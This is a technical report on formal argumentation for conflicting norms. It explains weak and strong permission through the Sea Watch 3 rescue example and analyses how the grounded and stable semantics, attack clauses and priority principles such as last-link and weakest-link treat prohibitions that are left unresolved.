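# Conflicting Norms in Formal Argumentation: Grounded and Stable Extensions, and When Neither a Prohibition nor Its Permission Is Justified

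## Obligations, prohibitions and two kinds of permission

Deontic logic studies obligation, prohibition and permission. People use it to work out what follows from a body of norms, such as a statute or a contract. Norms can conflict, as when one requires an act that another of equal rank forbids. Formal argumentation, a family of methods from artificial intelligence, deals with such conflicts by turning norms into arguments that attack one another and then computing which conclusions are justified. Two of its standard methods, the grounded and the stable semantics, justify neither the prohibition in this conflict nor the corresponding permission, although one would expect a permission wherever a prohibition is missing.

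### The Sea Watch 3 example

Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, introduces the problem with a ship. In 2019 the Sea Watch 3, a vessel run by a German charity, was rescuing migrants in the Mediterranean. In the example, maritime law obliges any vessel near another in distress to assist it. An Italian decree bans the Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone, a belt of sea just outside territorial waters. A further norm of maritime law tells vessels that are permitted not to assist to alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area. As rules:

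```
r1: distress, proximity ⇒ obl(assistance)
r2: SeaWatch, migrants, ItalianContiguousZone ⇒ obl(¬assistance)
r3: perm(¬assistance) ⇒ obl(alertAuthorities) & obl(keepClear)
```

Here obl(a) means that a is obligatory, perm(a) means that a is permitted, and ¬ means "not". The arrow means that if everything on its left holds, what is on its right normally follows.

Suppose a migrant boat gets into distress inside the zone, near the Sea Watch 3. The conditions of r1 and r2 both hold, and the rules don't rank one above the other. The crew alert the authorities but stay in the area and eventually help. If the conflict between r1 and r2 leaves the ship permitted not to assist, then r3 applies and the crew have violated it by staying. If the conflict yields no such permission, r3 does not apply and they had no duty to leave.

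In *Deontic Argumentation*, Governatori and Rotolo put the same puzzle in terms of penalties. One norm requires C, another forbids C, and a third requires D if C is permitted. Violating each norm carries a separate sanction. Someone who does neither C nor D incurs the third sanction only if C counts as permitted.

The example departs from the facts. The real rescue took place off Libya, and the ban that the captain, Carola Rackete, defied concerned landing the migrants on Lampedusa, as the Italian news agency ANSA (2020) reported. Rule r3 also does not closely match the treaty provision, which does not include keeping clear. That provision, from the international convention on safety at sea and quoted in the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), requires a ship's master to go to the assistance of people in distress. A master who finds this impossible or unreasonable must log the reason,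 taking into account a recommendation to inform the rescue service.

The courts also settled the conflict that the example leaves open. Italy's Court of Cassation held that the duty to rescue includes bringing people to a place of safety, and that this duty justified the captain's conduct, according to the Center for Inter-legality Research's *Sea Watch 3 (Carola Rackete), Corte di Cassazione, 16 January 2020*. Litigation over the ship continued until 2026, when a Palermo court found its detention unjustified and ordered Italy to pay over €76,000, as Brussels Signal's *Italy forced to pay Sea Watch despite illegal docking with migrants* (2026) reported. The formal question concerns the position before any such ruling, when a reasoner has both norms and no ground for preferring either.

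### Weak and strong permission

The symbol obl can express both obligation and prohibition. Forbidding an act is the same as making its omission obligatory, so the prohibition of a is written obl(¬a). The decree in r2 has this form.

Permission is harder to define. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) recounts how the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded deontic logic in 1951 on an analogy with possibility. Something is possible if its opposite is not necessary; likewise, a would be permitted if ¬a is not obligatory. On this view, permission is the absence of a prohibition. By 1963 von Wright had changed his mind. In a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, available online as the Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*, he calls his earlier view a serious error.

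Von Wright argues that nobody can list all conceivable acts, because new ones appear as skills and institutions change. People could not get drunk, he remarks, before they learned to distil alcohol. Any lawgiver will therefore have given no thought to a great many acts. Those acts are not forbidden, and in a thin sense one may call them permitted, but the lawgiver has not permitted them. Von Wright therefore distinguishes weak permission from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden. It is strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and the authority has also subjected it to a norm. Strong permission implies weak permission, but weak permission does not imply strong permission. He writes, "Weak permissions are not prescriptions or norms at all."

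An authority can grant a strong permission deliberately, but the permission can also follow logically from other norms the authority has issued. Usually it follows from an obligation, since whoever must do a may do a. From here on, perm(a) denotes a strong permission, which follows from a norm permitting a or from an obligation to do a. The weak permission permw(a) requires only that obl(¬a) is not established.

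The difference between strong and weak permission matters in legal practice. The legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio saw permissive norms mainly as ways to repeal a prohibition or make an exception to it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives an Australian example, in which a statute bans engaging in credit activities and a licence lifts the ban for its holder. But a strong permission can also have an effect when there is no earlier prohibition to lift. Hansen and van der Torre retell an example from the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, in which a king, Rex, appoints a Minister who may make laws but may not change the king's own. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. The Minister then bans hunting for the whole week, but the ban has no effect on Saturday. If hunting on Saturday had been only weakly permitted, the ban would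 have ended the permission at once.

Von Wright finds two sensible readings of the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, whose criminal-law form is *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without a law). He denies that either makes it a definition of permission as the absence of prohibition. On the first, the maxim limits the authority's right to punish. On the second, it is a norm that permits everything the system has not already forbidden. A legal system may lack such a norm, and he thinks the jurist Hans Kelsen was wrong to hold that every legal order is automatically free of gaps. Neither reading is much help in the Sea Watch 3 case, because to apply the maxim one must already know whether the act counts as forbidden.

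According to the same discussion, a system cannot consistently forbid both doing a thing and leaving it undone, but it can permit both. Weak permissions to assist and not to assist would therefore be compatible, although the obligations behind them conflict.

The distinction also makes r3 ambiguous, because its premise is perm(¬assistance). If that means only strong permission, the decree is the only thing in the example that could supply it, since an obligation not to assist implies a permission not to assist. But the decree is itself one side of the unresolved conflict. For the conflict to trigger r3, "permitted" must also cover weak permission, and Governatori takes it that way when he describes the reading on which the ship has to leave. He also considers a redraft in which any vessel for which the obligation to assist "does not hold" must keep clear. One can then argue that the conflict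 is enough to bring the duty to keep clear into force, without relying on permission. This mostly moves the difficulty to deciding whether an obligation in unresolved conflict holds.

### How a prohibition can fail

An action is weakly permitted when its prohibition is not established, which can happen in different ways. For example, if Italy had issued no decree, no norm would support the prohibition on assisting, obl(¬assistance), so assisting would be weakly permitted.

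Suppose instead that the decree exists but the ship is outside the contiguous zone. The conditions of r2 then do not hold, and Governatori treats the case as if there were no norm. Italian criminal procedure similarly requires acquittal when the facts do not amount to a crime. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a public officer who signs a forged document without knowing that it is forged. The law punishes officers who do this intentionally. That prohibition remains in force but does not cover these facts, so the signing is weakly permitted.

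Neither of these cases is in dispute, but a conflict arises when the ship is inside the zone. The prohibition then applies, and the only obstacle to concluding obl(¬assistance) is r1, an applicable norm of equal strength that requires assistance. A literal a (a simple statement or its negation) is conflicted when one applicable norm supports obl(a) and another supports obl(¬a). One option is to accept that the reasoner has established neither obligation, and to infer both weak permissions from that failure. The other is to isolate the conflict and infer nothing from it. There are arguments for both options, and von Wright's original case for weak permission does not obviously decide between them, because he had in mind acts that the lawgiver had never considered, whereas two norms cover this one.

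### Why standard deontic logic cannot hold the conflict

One might hope to write down both obligations in an ordinary deontic logic and see what follows. Unfortunately everything does. The system known as standard deontic logic includes an axiom, often called D, to the effect that obligations never conflict:

```
obl(a) → ¬obl(¬a)
```

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains why the axiom is valid there. In that logic, a is obligatory when it is true in every acceptable world, meaning every way things could be that meets the norms. The logic assumes that there is always at least one such world. If a and ¬a were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

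In this logic, the ship's obligation obl(assistance) implies ¬obl(¬assistance) by axiom D. This contradicts the decree, which gives obl(¬assistance). In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that the ship is obliged to sail to Oslo and that it is obliged not to. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) use the term "deontic explosion" for the step from a pair of conflicting obligations to an arbitrary obligation.

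Deleting the axiom does not solve this problem. The rest of the system still lets one combine obl(a) and obl(¬a) into obl(a ∧ ¬a), an obligation to do both, and since an impossible statement implies any b, obl(b) follows. A natural fix is to allow such combinations only when the parts are jointly possible. In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre point out that even this can fail, as it does in several systems with a built-in consistency check. One can weaken obl(a) to obl(a ∨ b), an obligation to do a or b. This is compatible with obl(¬a), so the check lets the two combine, and obl(b) follows because doing a or b without doing a requires doing b. Some newer systems block the derivation by giving up the weakening step.

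Explosion can occur even when no legislature has contradicted itself. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man, Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The situation is ordinary, but its most direct translation into standard deontic logic implies that Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to, and every statement follows from that contradiction.

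### Defeasible rules

To handle conflicting norms, Governatori and others keep both norms as rules and restrict which conclusions can be drawn from them. The rules are defeasible, meaning that their conclusions normally follow but are withdrawn when there is sufficient evidence against them. In their example of a park closed to vehicles, one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If the rules are unranked, neither conclusion follows in an emergency, so entering is neither forbidden nor obligatory. Learning of the emergency therefore removes the earlier conclusion that a vehicle must not enter. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. The conflict also causes no explosion, because the two obligations appear together only as the heads of competing rules and are never both derived.

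The conclusion of one such rule may be a premise of the next, which is how r3 would pass the effects of the conflict on to a new duty. In the weak reading, though, r3 depends on the logic failing to derive obl(¬enter), the prohibition on entering the park. The logic does fail to derive it, but it does not derive ¬obl(¬enter), the absence of that prohibition, either. Governatori and colleagues count the failure as enough for weak permission, but this verdict depends on having a precise test for when a derivation has failed.

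An argumentation semantics determines which sets of the arguments generated by the rules can be accepted together, given the attacks among them. These sets are called extensions. A conclusion is justified when every extension contains some argument for it.

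## Turning norms into arguments and attacks

An argumentation semantics takes as input a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A statute contains neither, so someone has to write its norms as rules, and a fixed procedure then generates the arguments and attacks from those rules. Governatori defined such a procedure in 2024, and Governatori and Rotolo reused it almost unchanged in 2025.

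### Building the arguments

The procedure starts from a deontic argumentation theory, which is a pair (F, R). F is a finite set of facts, such as distress. R is a finite set of rules, each with a list of premises and one conclusion:

```
a1, ..., an ⇒ c
```

A rule's premises may be plain literals or literals under obl, perm or permw. Its conclusion may take any of these forms except permw, because a norm that explicitly permits something creates a strong permission. A rule without premises is an unconditional norm.

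For the Sea Watch 3, the facts are distress, proximity, SeaWatch, migrants and ItalianContiguousZone. Rules r1 and r2 can go in as they stand. Rule r3 cannot, because it has two obligations in its conclusion, so it has to become two rules. Its premise also needs a decision. When a norm has a permission among its conditions, Governatori and Rotolo read "permitted" as "strongly or weakly permitted". An "or" would normally take two rules, but here the weak version is enough. Only an argument for obl(assistance) can attack permw(¬assistance), and an argument for the strong permission attacks every such argument in turn. So wherever the strong permission holds, the weak one holds too. This leaves:

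```
r3a: permw(¬assistance) ⇒ obl(alertAuthorities)
r3b: permw(¬assistance) ⇒ obl(keepClear)
```

In the longer version of their paper, Governatori and Rotolo rewrite the denial of an obligation, ¬obl(a), as perm(¬a), so that "a master is not obliged to wait" becomes a strong permission not to wait. This suits a provision that grants an exemption, but for a provision that applies when nobody has established a duty, the right premise is permw(¬wait).

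Given the facts and rules, there are four ways to form an argument:

1. For every literal l, there is a one-step argument for permw(l).
2. Every fact is an argument for itself.
3. If a rule has premises a1, ..., an and there is an argument for each of them, then joining these arguments gives an argument for the rule's conclusion.
4. Any argument for obl(l) extends by one step to an argument for perm(l).

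The papers call the arguments of the first kind imaginary and all others natural. A plainer name for the imaginary ones is weak-permission arguments. They exist whatever the norms are, and they express a presumption that everything is permitted, which other arguments may overturn. The ship example has eight atomic statements and therefore sixteen weak-permission arguments, including a pointless one for permw(distress).

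The fourth way corresponds to axiom D of standard deontic logic, but here it only adds a step to an argument, and other arguments can attack the result.

The subarguments of an argument are the argument itself and every argument used to build it. For example, the argument for obl(keepClear) has two subarguments, itself and permw(¬assistance). The argument for obl(assistance) has three, itself and the facts distress and proximity. Rules that form a cycle produce infinitely many arguments, so a program that builds arguments must check that no chain repeats a rule.

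### The four attack clauses

Write ~l for the opposite of l, so that ~a is ¬a and ~¬a is a. According to the definition that Governatori and Rotolo print, an argument X attacks an argument Y in any of these cases:

1. Y is the argument permw(l), and X concludes obl(~l).
2. Some subargument of Y concludes the plain literal l, and X concludes ~l.
3. Some subargument of Y concludes obl(l) or perm(l), and X concludes obl(~l).
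4. Some subargument of Y concludes obl(l), and X concludes perm(~l).

Clause 2 covers disputes about the facts of the case. Even listed facts can be attacked. If a rule concludes ¬distress, the resulting argument and the fact distress attack each other. Clauses 3 and 4 cover disputes about norms. An obligation to do something conflicts with an obligation or a strong permission not to do it, but two permissions never conflict.

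In clause 1, an argument for obl(¬a) attacks permw(a), but permw(a) does not attack obl(¬a). A weak permission rests only on a presumption, which gives no reason to think that the prohibition fails, whereas a strong permission rests on a norm that is a reason against the prohibition. Governatori compares weak permission to negation as failure, the convention in logic programming by which a program that cannot derive a statement treats it as false.

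If the attack ran both ways, every obligation would be attacked by a weak permission, because there is a weak-permission argument for every literal. Even with a single uncontested norm ⇒ obl(¬a), the obligation and permw(a) would attack each other. The grounded semantics accepts neither side of an unresolved mutual attack, so it would never justify any obligation.

All four clauses use only the final conclusion of the attacking argument X. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, defend this choice with an example about a penguin called Tweety. One argument concludes that Tweety flies, because birds fly. Another concludes that Tweety does not fly, because penguins don't, and the two attack each other. The second argument can be extended with the rule that animals that do not fly have no wings, to conclude that Tweety has no wings. Someone disputing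 the claim that Tweety flies would reply that Tweety does not fly, rather than that it has no wings. If the longer argument also counted as an attacker, so would every further extension, and the number of attacks could grow without limit.

Governatori and Rotolo's short abstract in the DEON proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2025), reverses these roles by placing the conflict between the attacker's subarguments and the target's final conclusion. Under that wording, an argument against an obligation would no longer attack the further duties built on it. The full versions of the paper have the roles the right way round, apart from one gap in clause 1.

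### The gap in clause 1

Clauses 2, 3 and 4 allow Y to be attacked through one of its subarguments, but clause 1 does not. As printed, clause 1 applies only if Y is the bare argument permw(l), so it does not produce an attack on an argument that uses permw(l) as a premise.

This gives the wrong result in the ship example. Suppose there is no Italian decree, so that r1 is the only norm about assisting. The ship must then assist, and the argument for obl(assistance) has no attacker. That argument attacks permw(¬assistance), as it should, but nothing attacks the argument for obl(keepClear), which applies r3b to that weak permission. Grounded and stable semantics both accept every unattacked argument, so the ship would have a duty to assist and also a duty to keep clear of the rescue area, even though the second duty depends on a permission the ship does not have.

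This is almost certainly a slip. The longer version of *Deontic Argumentation* contains a later example with these rules:

```
⇒ a
a ⇒ obl(b)
permw(¬b) ⇒ d
⇒ perm(¬b)
perm(¬b) ⇒ e
```

There, Governatori and Rotolo list the argument for obl(b) as attacking both permw(¬b) and the argument for d built on it. They pass the attack on in the same way in two other examples. One of these also appears in the workshop version of November 2025, where Governatori and Rotolo nevertheless print clause 1 in its old form. The definition they actually use must therefore be:

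1. Some subargument of Y concludes permw(l), and X concludes obl(~l).

This wording still covers the bare argument permw(l), because every argument is a subargument of itself. This report uses it in place of the printed clause from here on. With the correction, anything that attacks a subargument also attacks the whole argument, so a semantics based on defending arguments against their attackers cannot accept a conclusion while leaving out an argument it depends on. An implementation that does so probably follows the printed clause.

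### Rebuttal, attack on a subargument and undercut

One of the two kinds of attack defined so far is rebuttal, an attack on the final conclusion of an argument. The arguments from r1 and r2 rebut each other because their conclusions are obl(assistance) and obl(¬assistance).

An attack on a subargument is aimed at an intermediate conclusion. Suppose the ship's owners add a rule that a crew with a duty to assist must record the time in the log:

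```
obl(assistance) ⇒ obl(logEntry)
```

The argument for obl(¬assistance) attacks the argument for obl(logEntry), even though the decree does not cover logs, because the argument for obl(logEntry) contains obl(assistance). This attack is one-way, since the conclusion obl(logEntry) is compatible with the decree. Governatori's remark that only the attack on a weak permission is one-way is therefore true of pairs of conflicting conclusions, but not of all pairs of arguments.

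Other systems use a separate term, undermining, for an attack on a premise. Here each fact is itself a small argument, so an attack on a premise is an attack on a subargument. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring formal arguments in ordinary language, uses the same simplification.

Undercut is a different kind of attack, which none of the four clauses provides. It attacks the step from a reason to a conclusion and leaves the conclusion open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the distinction between rebutting and undercutting to the philosopher John Pollock. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, which is normally a reason to think it is red. Then one learns that a red light is shining on it. This is no reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. But the object's looking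 red is no longer a reliable reason to think it is red.

In law, an undercutter says that a norm does not apply here. Van der Torre and Villata (2014), in *An ASPIC-based legal argumentation framework for deontic reasoning*, give an example about three people in closed spaces, where a norm forbids smoking:

- John has no special circumstances, so the norm forbids John to smoke.
- Mary needs to smoke on medical grounds. Another norm says that people in this position are not forbidden to smoke. It contradicts the conclusion of the ban, so it yields a rebuttal.
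- Tom is in a private space. Another norm says that the ban is not applicable in private spaces. It doesn't say whether Tom may smoke, but it blocks the step from "Tom is in a closed space" to "Tom must not smoke", so it yields an undercut.

Mary has a norm in her favour, so she has a strong permission if that norm prevails. Tom has no such norm, but if nothing else forbids smoking where he is, the prohibition fails for lack of an applicable norm and smoking is weakly permitted.

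To express an undercut directly, a system needs names for its rules, so that an argument can conclude that a named rule does not apply. Governatori's rules carry labels, but the labels are not part of the language. One workaround is to add the exception to the premises of the ban:

```
closedSpace, ¬privateSpace ⇒ obl(¬smoke)
```

The modeller must then list ¬privateSpace as a fact for John and for everyone else the ban should reach. Another workaround treats the norm's applicability as a further premise:

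```
⇒ banApplies
closedSpace, banApplies ⇒ obl(¬smoke)
privateSpace ⇒ ¬banApplies
```

This turns the undercut into an attack on a subargument. But clause 2 makes the conflict over banApplies mutual, so the default assumption that the ban applies also attacks the exception. The exception wins only if it outranks the default. By contrast, Modgil and Prakken argue that a true undercut should succeed whatever the ranking, because it already expresses a preference for not drawing the conclusion.

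The papers on weak permission use "undercut" in two other senses. Governatori, both alone and with Rotolo, calls an attack on a subargument an "undercutting attack". Governatori and Rotolo later apply the term to sets of arguments. A set S supports an argument if it contains all of that argument's proper subarguments, and S undercuts an argument Y if it supports some argument that attacks a proper natural subargument of Y. It would be better to say that S disables Y.

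In the five-rule example above, the set containing only the argument for a supports the argument for obl(b). The argument for obl(b) attacks perm(¬b), on which the argument for e depends, so the set disables the argument for e. The argument for obl(b) also attacks the argument for d, but the set does not disable it, because the subargument under attack is a weak-permission argument, which the definition excludes. This exclusion matters only for the semantics that Governatori and Rotolo go on to propose.

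### The two-norm theory

Two small theories are enough to show how the semantics behave. The first, which Governatori uses, contains no facts and only a bare conflict:

```
⇒ obl(a)
⇒ obl(¬a)
```

It has six arguments:

| Argument | Built on | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | – | obl(a) | N2, N4, V2 |
| N2 | – | obl(¬a) | N1, N3, V1 |
| N3 | N1 | perm(a) | N2, N4 |
| N4 | N2 | perm(¬a) | N1, N3 |
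| V1 | – | permw(a) | none |
| V2 | – | permw(¬a) | none |

The obligation N1 attacks N2 by clause 3 because the two are opposite obligations. N1 also attacks N4, because N4 is built on N2, and V2, because someone who must do a has no weak permission to omit it. The strong permission N3 attacks N2 by clause 4, and so also attacks N4. The attacks by N2 and N4 mirror these, making ten attacks in all.

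V1 and V2 attack nothing. Whether a reasoner may accept them depends entirely on the status of N1 and N2. The correction to clause 1 makes no difference here because no argument uses a weak permission as a premise, so the list matches the printed one.

### The six-rule theory

The second theory, from Governatori and Rotolo, shows how a conflict affects later reasoning. It has one fact, a, and these rules:

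```
⇒ obl(p)              ⇒ obl(¬p)
obl(p) ⇒ obl(q)       ⇒ obl(¬q)
permw(p) ⇒ s          perm(q) ⇒ t
```

The norms conflict directly over p. One side of the conflict, obl(p), leads to obl(q), which conflicts with an independent norm requiring ¬q. The rule for s draws its conclusion from a weak permission, and the rule for t from a strong one. No rule uses the fact a, which is unrelated to the act a in the two-norm theory.

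| Argument | Built on | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | – | a | none |
| A1 | – | obl(p) | A2, A6, W2 |
| A2 | – | obl(¬p) | A1, A3, A5, A7, A9, A10, W1 |
| A3 | A1 | obl(q) | A4, A8, W4 |
| A4 | – | obl(¬q) | A3, A7, A10, W3 |
| A5 | A1 | perm(p) | A2, A6 |
| A6 | A2 | perm(¬p) | A1, A3, A5, A7, A10 |
| A7 | A3 | perm(q) | A4, A8 |
| A8 | A4 | perm(¬q) | A3, A7, A10 |
| A9 | W1 | s | none |
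| A10 | A7 | t | none |
| W1 | – | permw(p) | none |
| W2 | – | permw(¬p) | none |
| W3 | – | permw(q) | none |
| W4 | – | permw(¬q) | none |

There are also weak-permission arguments for a, s, t and their negations. The theory has no obligations about any of these literals, so nothing attacks these arguments.

The table has 29 attacks, but both versions of the paper list only 27. One missing attack is A2 on A7. A7, the argument for perm(q), rests on obl(q), which rests on obl(p), and A2 attacks obl(p). The omission must be an oversight, because the printed list includes A2's attack on A10, which is A7 with one more step. The other missing attack, A2 on A9, depends on the corrected clause 1. Governatori and Rotolo rely on both missing attacks when they return to this theory to illustrate their own semantics. They also print A9 with the fact a as an extra premise, although the rule for s does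 not include it.

The chain from p to t shows that a conflict over one act can affect a conclusion several steps away. A4 and A8, which are arguments against q, attack A10, and so do A2 and A6, although neither of those concerns q or t. A10 attacks nothing, because no argument concludes ¬t, so it does not affect the conflict in return.

### Norms as rules or as premises

Governatori makes each norm a rule of inference. Others build on ASPIC+, a general framework for constructing arguments. As *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) summarises it, ASPIC+ divides premises into axioms, which nobody can challenge, and ordinary premises. It also divides rules into strict ones, which are always valid, and defeasible ones. Nobody may attack the conclusion of a strict rule directly, only the ordinary premises and defeasible rules that support it.

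One could therefore make the step from obl(a) to perm(a) strict without changing the attacks above. Only an argument for obl(¬a) can rebut perm(a), and that argument also attacks the obl(a) from which perm(a) is derived.

Van der Torre and Villata treat norms as premises. A norm is a sentence in the knowledge base, and one general rule, defeasible modus ponens, combines it with facts to reach its conclusion. This allows arguments about the norms themselves. In the smoking example, each norm counts as valid because Parliament enacted it and a further norm says that whatever Parliament enacts is valid. Governatori's encoding can't represent such arguments, since a rule is either present or absent. But Van der Torre and Villata only illustrate the richer system. To prove results that connect their arguments with deontic logic, they use a simpler version in which the only attacks are between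 opposite literals.

They write permission as the negation of an obligation, so a norm permitting a concludes ¬O¬a. This permission and the obligation O¬a attack each other, much as in clauses 3 and 4. But every permission needs a norm that grants it, and van der Torre and Villata liken these permissions to strong ones. The system has no counterpart to the default argument for permw(a), so the question of what follows from a failed prohibition does not arise.

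They also have to decide, as anyone encoding norms must, whether a duty to do b can trigger a norm that applies if b. In one version of their system it cannot, so no duty to do c follows from a fact a, a norm requiring b if a, and a norm requiring c if b. In another version, an obligation can satisfy the premise. Governatori leaves the choice to the modeller, who writes either b or obl(b) as the premise.

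The choice of encoding can create or remove a conflict. In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours but does not go. If the norm about telling them that he is coming is go ⇒ obl(tell), it never applies, and his only duty about telling is not to tell them. If the norm is obl(go) ⇒ obl(tell), it does apply, and Jones has arguments both for a duty to tell them and for a duty not to. The second encoding produces a conflict that a more careful reading of the norm might have avoided, so one should check that the norms really conflict before asking what the conflict permits.

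*From Classical to Non-Monotonic Deontic Logic using ASPIC+* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2019) goes further in treating norms as premises. It takes all its rules from two deontic logics, one weaker than the other. Whatever the weaker logic proves becomes a strict rule, and whatever only the stronger logic proves becomes a defeasible rule. In the paper's example, one may use one's knife, murder is forbidden, and it is possible to murder with a knife. The stronger logic extends a permission to every more specific form of the permitted act, so it supports one argument that one may use the knife to cut bread and another that one may use it to murder. The prohibition of murder supports an argument against the permission to murder with the knife, but not against the permission to cut bread with it.

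This method can find conflicts that nobody wrote into the rules. Governatori's language has only literals, so "murder with a knife" would have to be a separate literal, and the modeller would have to supply the rules connecting it to murder and to knives. However, finding attacks in Governatori's system only requires comparing conclusions, whereas the logics of Dong and colleagues generate very many arguments. Dong and colleagues also deliberately leave weak permission out of the logic behind the strict rules, so their system has none.

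*A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) presents a more similar framework. It represents an argument as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and the premises below. A weak permission of *a* appears as a leaf labelled ¬O¬*a*, because no rule supports it. Whether an argument with such leaves stands depends on a set of other arguments, called an agglomeration set. For each such leaf, the set must include an argument whose conclusion is incompatible with the obligation O¬*a*.

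The 2018 framework can express some things the later encoding cannot, such as a fallback duty that arises when someone violates the original duty. But its notion of attack is much broader, because two arguments attack each other whenever any node of one is incompatible with any node of the other. The argument that Tweety has no wings would therefore attack the argument that Tweety flies, and in the six-rule theory the argument for t would attack obl(¬p). A leaf ¬O¬a would also attack an argument for O¬a, so merely presuming a permission would count against the prohibition. Under the 2024 definition, neither happens, because an argument attacks only through its final conclusion and weak permissions do not attack other arguments.

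## Ranking norms before the arguments are evaluated

In the two-norm theory, the arguments for obl(a) and obl(¬a) attack each other, and nothing in the theory favours either. But legal systems often supply a reason to prefer one norm to another. A reasoner can use that preference to discard some of the attacks before it computes any extension.

An attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the subargument it attacks. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) follows a common convention in calling a successful attack a defeat. The semantics then use only the defeats. Weak-permission arguments have no rank because they contain no norm, so every attack on them succeeds.

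### The two-norm theory with a ranking

Suppose that the norm ⇒ obl(a) outranks the norm ⇒ obl(¬a). The strong permissions N3 and N4 take the rank of the norm they rest on. Four of the ten attacks then fail:

| Argument | Conclusion | Attacks | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | obl(a) | N2, N4, V2 | N2, N4, V2 |
| N2 | obl(¬a) | N1, N3, V1 | V1 |
| N3 | perm(a) | N2, N4 | N2, N4 |
| N4 | perm(¬a) | N1, N3 | none |

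Nothing defeats N1 or N3 any longer, so both the grounded and the stable semantics accept them. N2 still defeats V1, the argument for permw(a), but N1 defeats N2 and so defends V1. The justified conclusions are obl(a), perm(a) and permw(a). As one would expect, the prohibition of a fails and its weak permission follows.

Here, an attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than its target. Liao and colleagues require the attacker to be at least as strong as its target. The two conditions are equivalent in their setting because they rank norms by number, and any two numbers can be compared. But if two norms are incomparable, neither is at least as strong as the other. Under their condition, both attacks would then fail, and the reasoner would accept obl(a) and obl(¬a) together.

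Governatori and Rotolo's formal theory does not rank norms. In an example where one norm overrides another, they simply list the attack in one direction.

### Authority, time and specificity

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, write that norms can be ranked by the authority that issued them, when they were issued, and how specific they are. Lawyers call the corresponding principles *lex superior*, *lex posterior* and *lex specialis*.

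In law the three principles have different effects. According to the summary by Burazin and Keršić (2024) in *Kritička analiza Guastinijeva shvaćanja sukoba*, a higher norm makes a lower one invalid, a later norm tacitly repeals an earlier one, and a more specific norm limits the scope of a general one. A priority relation treats all three alike, because the losing rule stays in the theory and still applies wherever the winning rule does not. That suits specificity, but if the person encoding the norms believes that one is invalid or repealed, they should delete it.

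The principles can also conflict. In the Sea Watch 3 example, the Italian decree prevails by time because it is later than the maritime duty to assist. Maritime law prevails by authority, at least according to an Italian tribunal, which Governatori notes ruled that way in this case. Scholars of maritime law debated the point. Specificity doesn't settle the conflict, because neither norm covers a subset of the other's cases. The duty to assist also applies to ships other than the Sea Watch 3, and the decree also applies to migrants who are not in distress.

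The principle that a later rule prevails over an earlier one conflicts with the principle that a special rule prevails over a general one whenever a legislature passes a general rule after a special one. According to lecture slides by Quintero, the outcome then depends on the circumstances, and the earlier special rule may prevail. If the later rule is also the special one, both principles give it priority.

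Someone building an artificial agent may want a fixed order instead. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, prove that in their system the later of two conflicting norms about the same behaviour always prevails where their contexts overlap. If your sister tells you to help her cook on Monday, and then tells you not to help in the morning, you must not help on Monday morning. This rule is reasonable when one person changes her mind, but it would be a poor one when a junior official's order contradicts an older statute.

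### From ranked norms to ranked arguments

An argument may use several norms of different rank, so ranking the norms does not by itself determine which of two arguments is stronger. The last-link principle compares only the last norm in each argument, while the weakest-link principle compares the lowest-ranking norm in each.

The order puzzle, which Liao and colleagues take from the philosopher John Horty, shows the difference. Corporal O'Reilly has three superiors. The Captain orders that the heat be on during the winter. The Major orders that the window stay closed during the winter. The Colonel orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on. It is winter. With h for "the heat is on" and o for "the window is open":

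```
Captain (rank 1):   winter ⇒ obl(h)
Major   (rank 2):   winter ⇒ obl(¬o)
Colonel (rank 3):   obl(h) ⇒ obl(o)
```

The premise obl(h) follows Liao and colleagues in letting one duty trigger another.

The argument for obl(o) uses the Captain's order and then the Colonel's, while the argument for obl(¬o) uses only the Major's. By last link, the Colonel's order (3) outranks the Major's (2), so the corporal must open the window. By weakest link, the Captain's order (1) ranks below the Major's (2), so the corporal must keep it closed. Either way, the corporal must turn on the heat, since nothing attacks the argument for obl(h).

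Each principle needs one refinement. When comparing weakest links, Liao and colleagues ignore any norms that the two arguments share. Suppose a norm of rank 1 gives obl(b). From obl(b), a norm of rank 2 gives obl(c) and a norm of rank 3 gives obl(¬c). The arguments for obl(c) and obl(¬c) both contain the norm of rank 1, so they would tie if that norm were counted. Without it, their weakest links have ranks 2 and 3, so obl(¬c) prevails.

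Under the last-link principle, an attacker must be compared with the subargument it attacks. The printed definition compares it with the whole target argument, but the paper's proofs and examples require the subargument. Otherwise, an argument could survive because its final norm ranks high, even though a norm it depends on is defeated. For example, the rule that a crew with a duty to assist must log the time could rank above the Italian decree, and the decree above the duty to assist. The reasoner would then reject the duty to assist but keep the duty to log the time.

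### Greedy and Reduction

Other researchers had already defined procedures for deriving obligations from ranked norms without building arguments. Liao and colleagues show that two of these procedures match the two principles.

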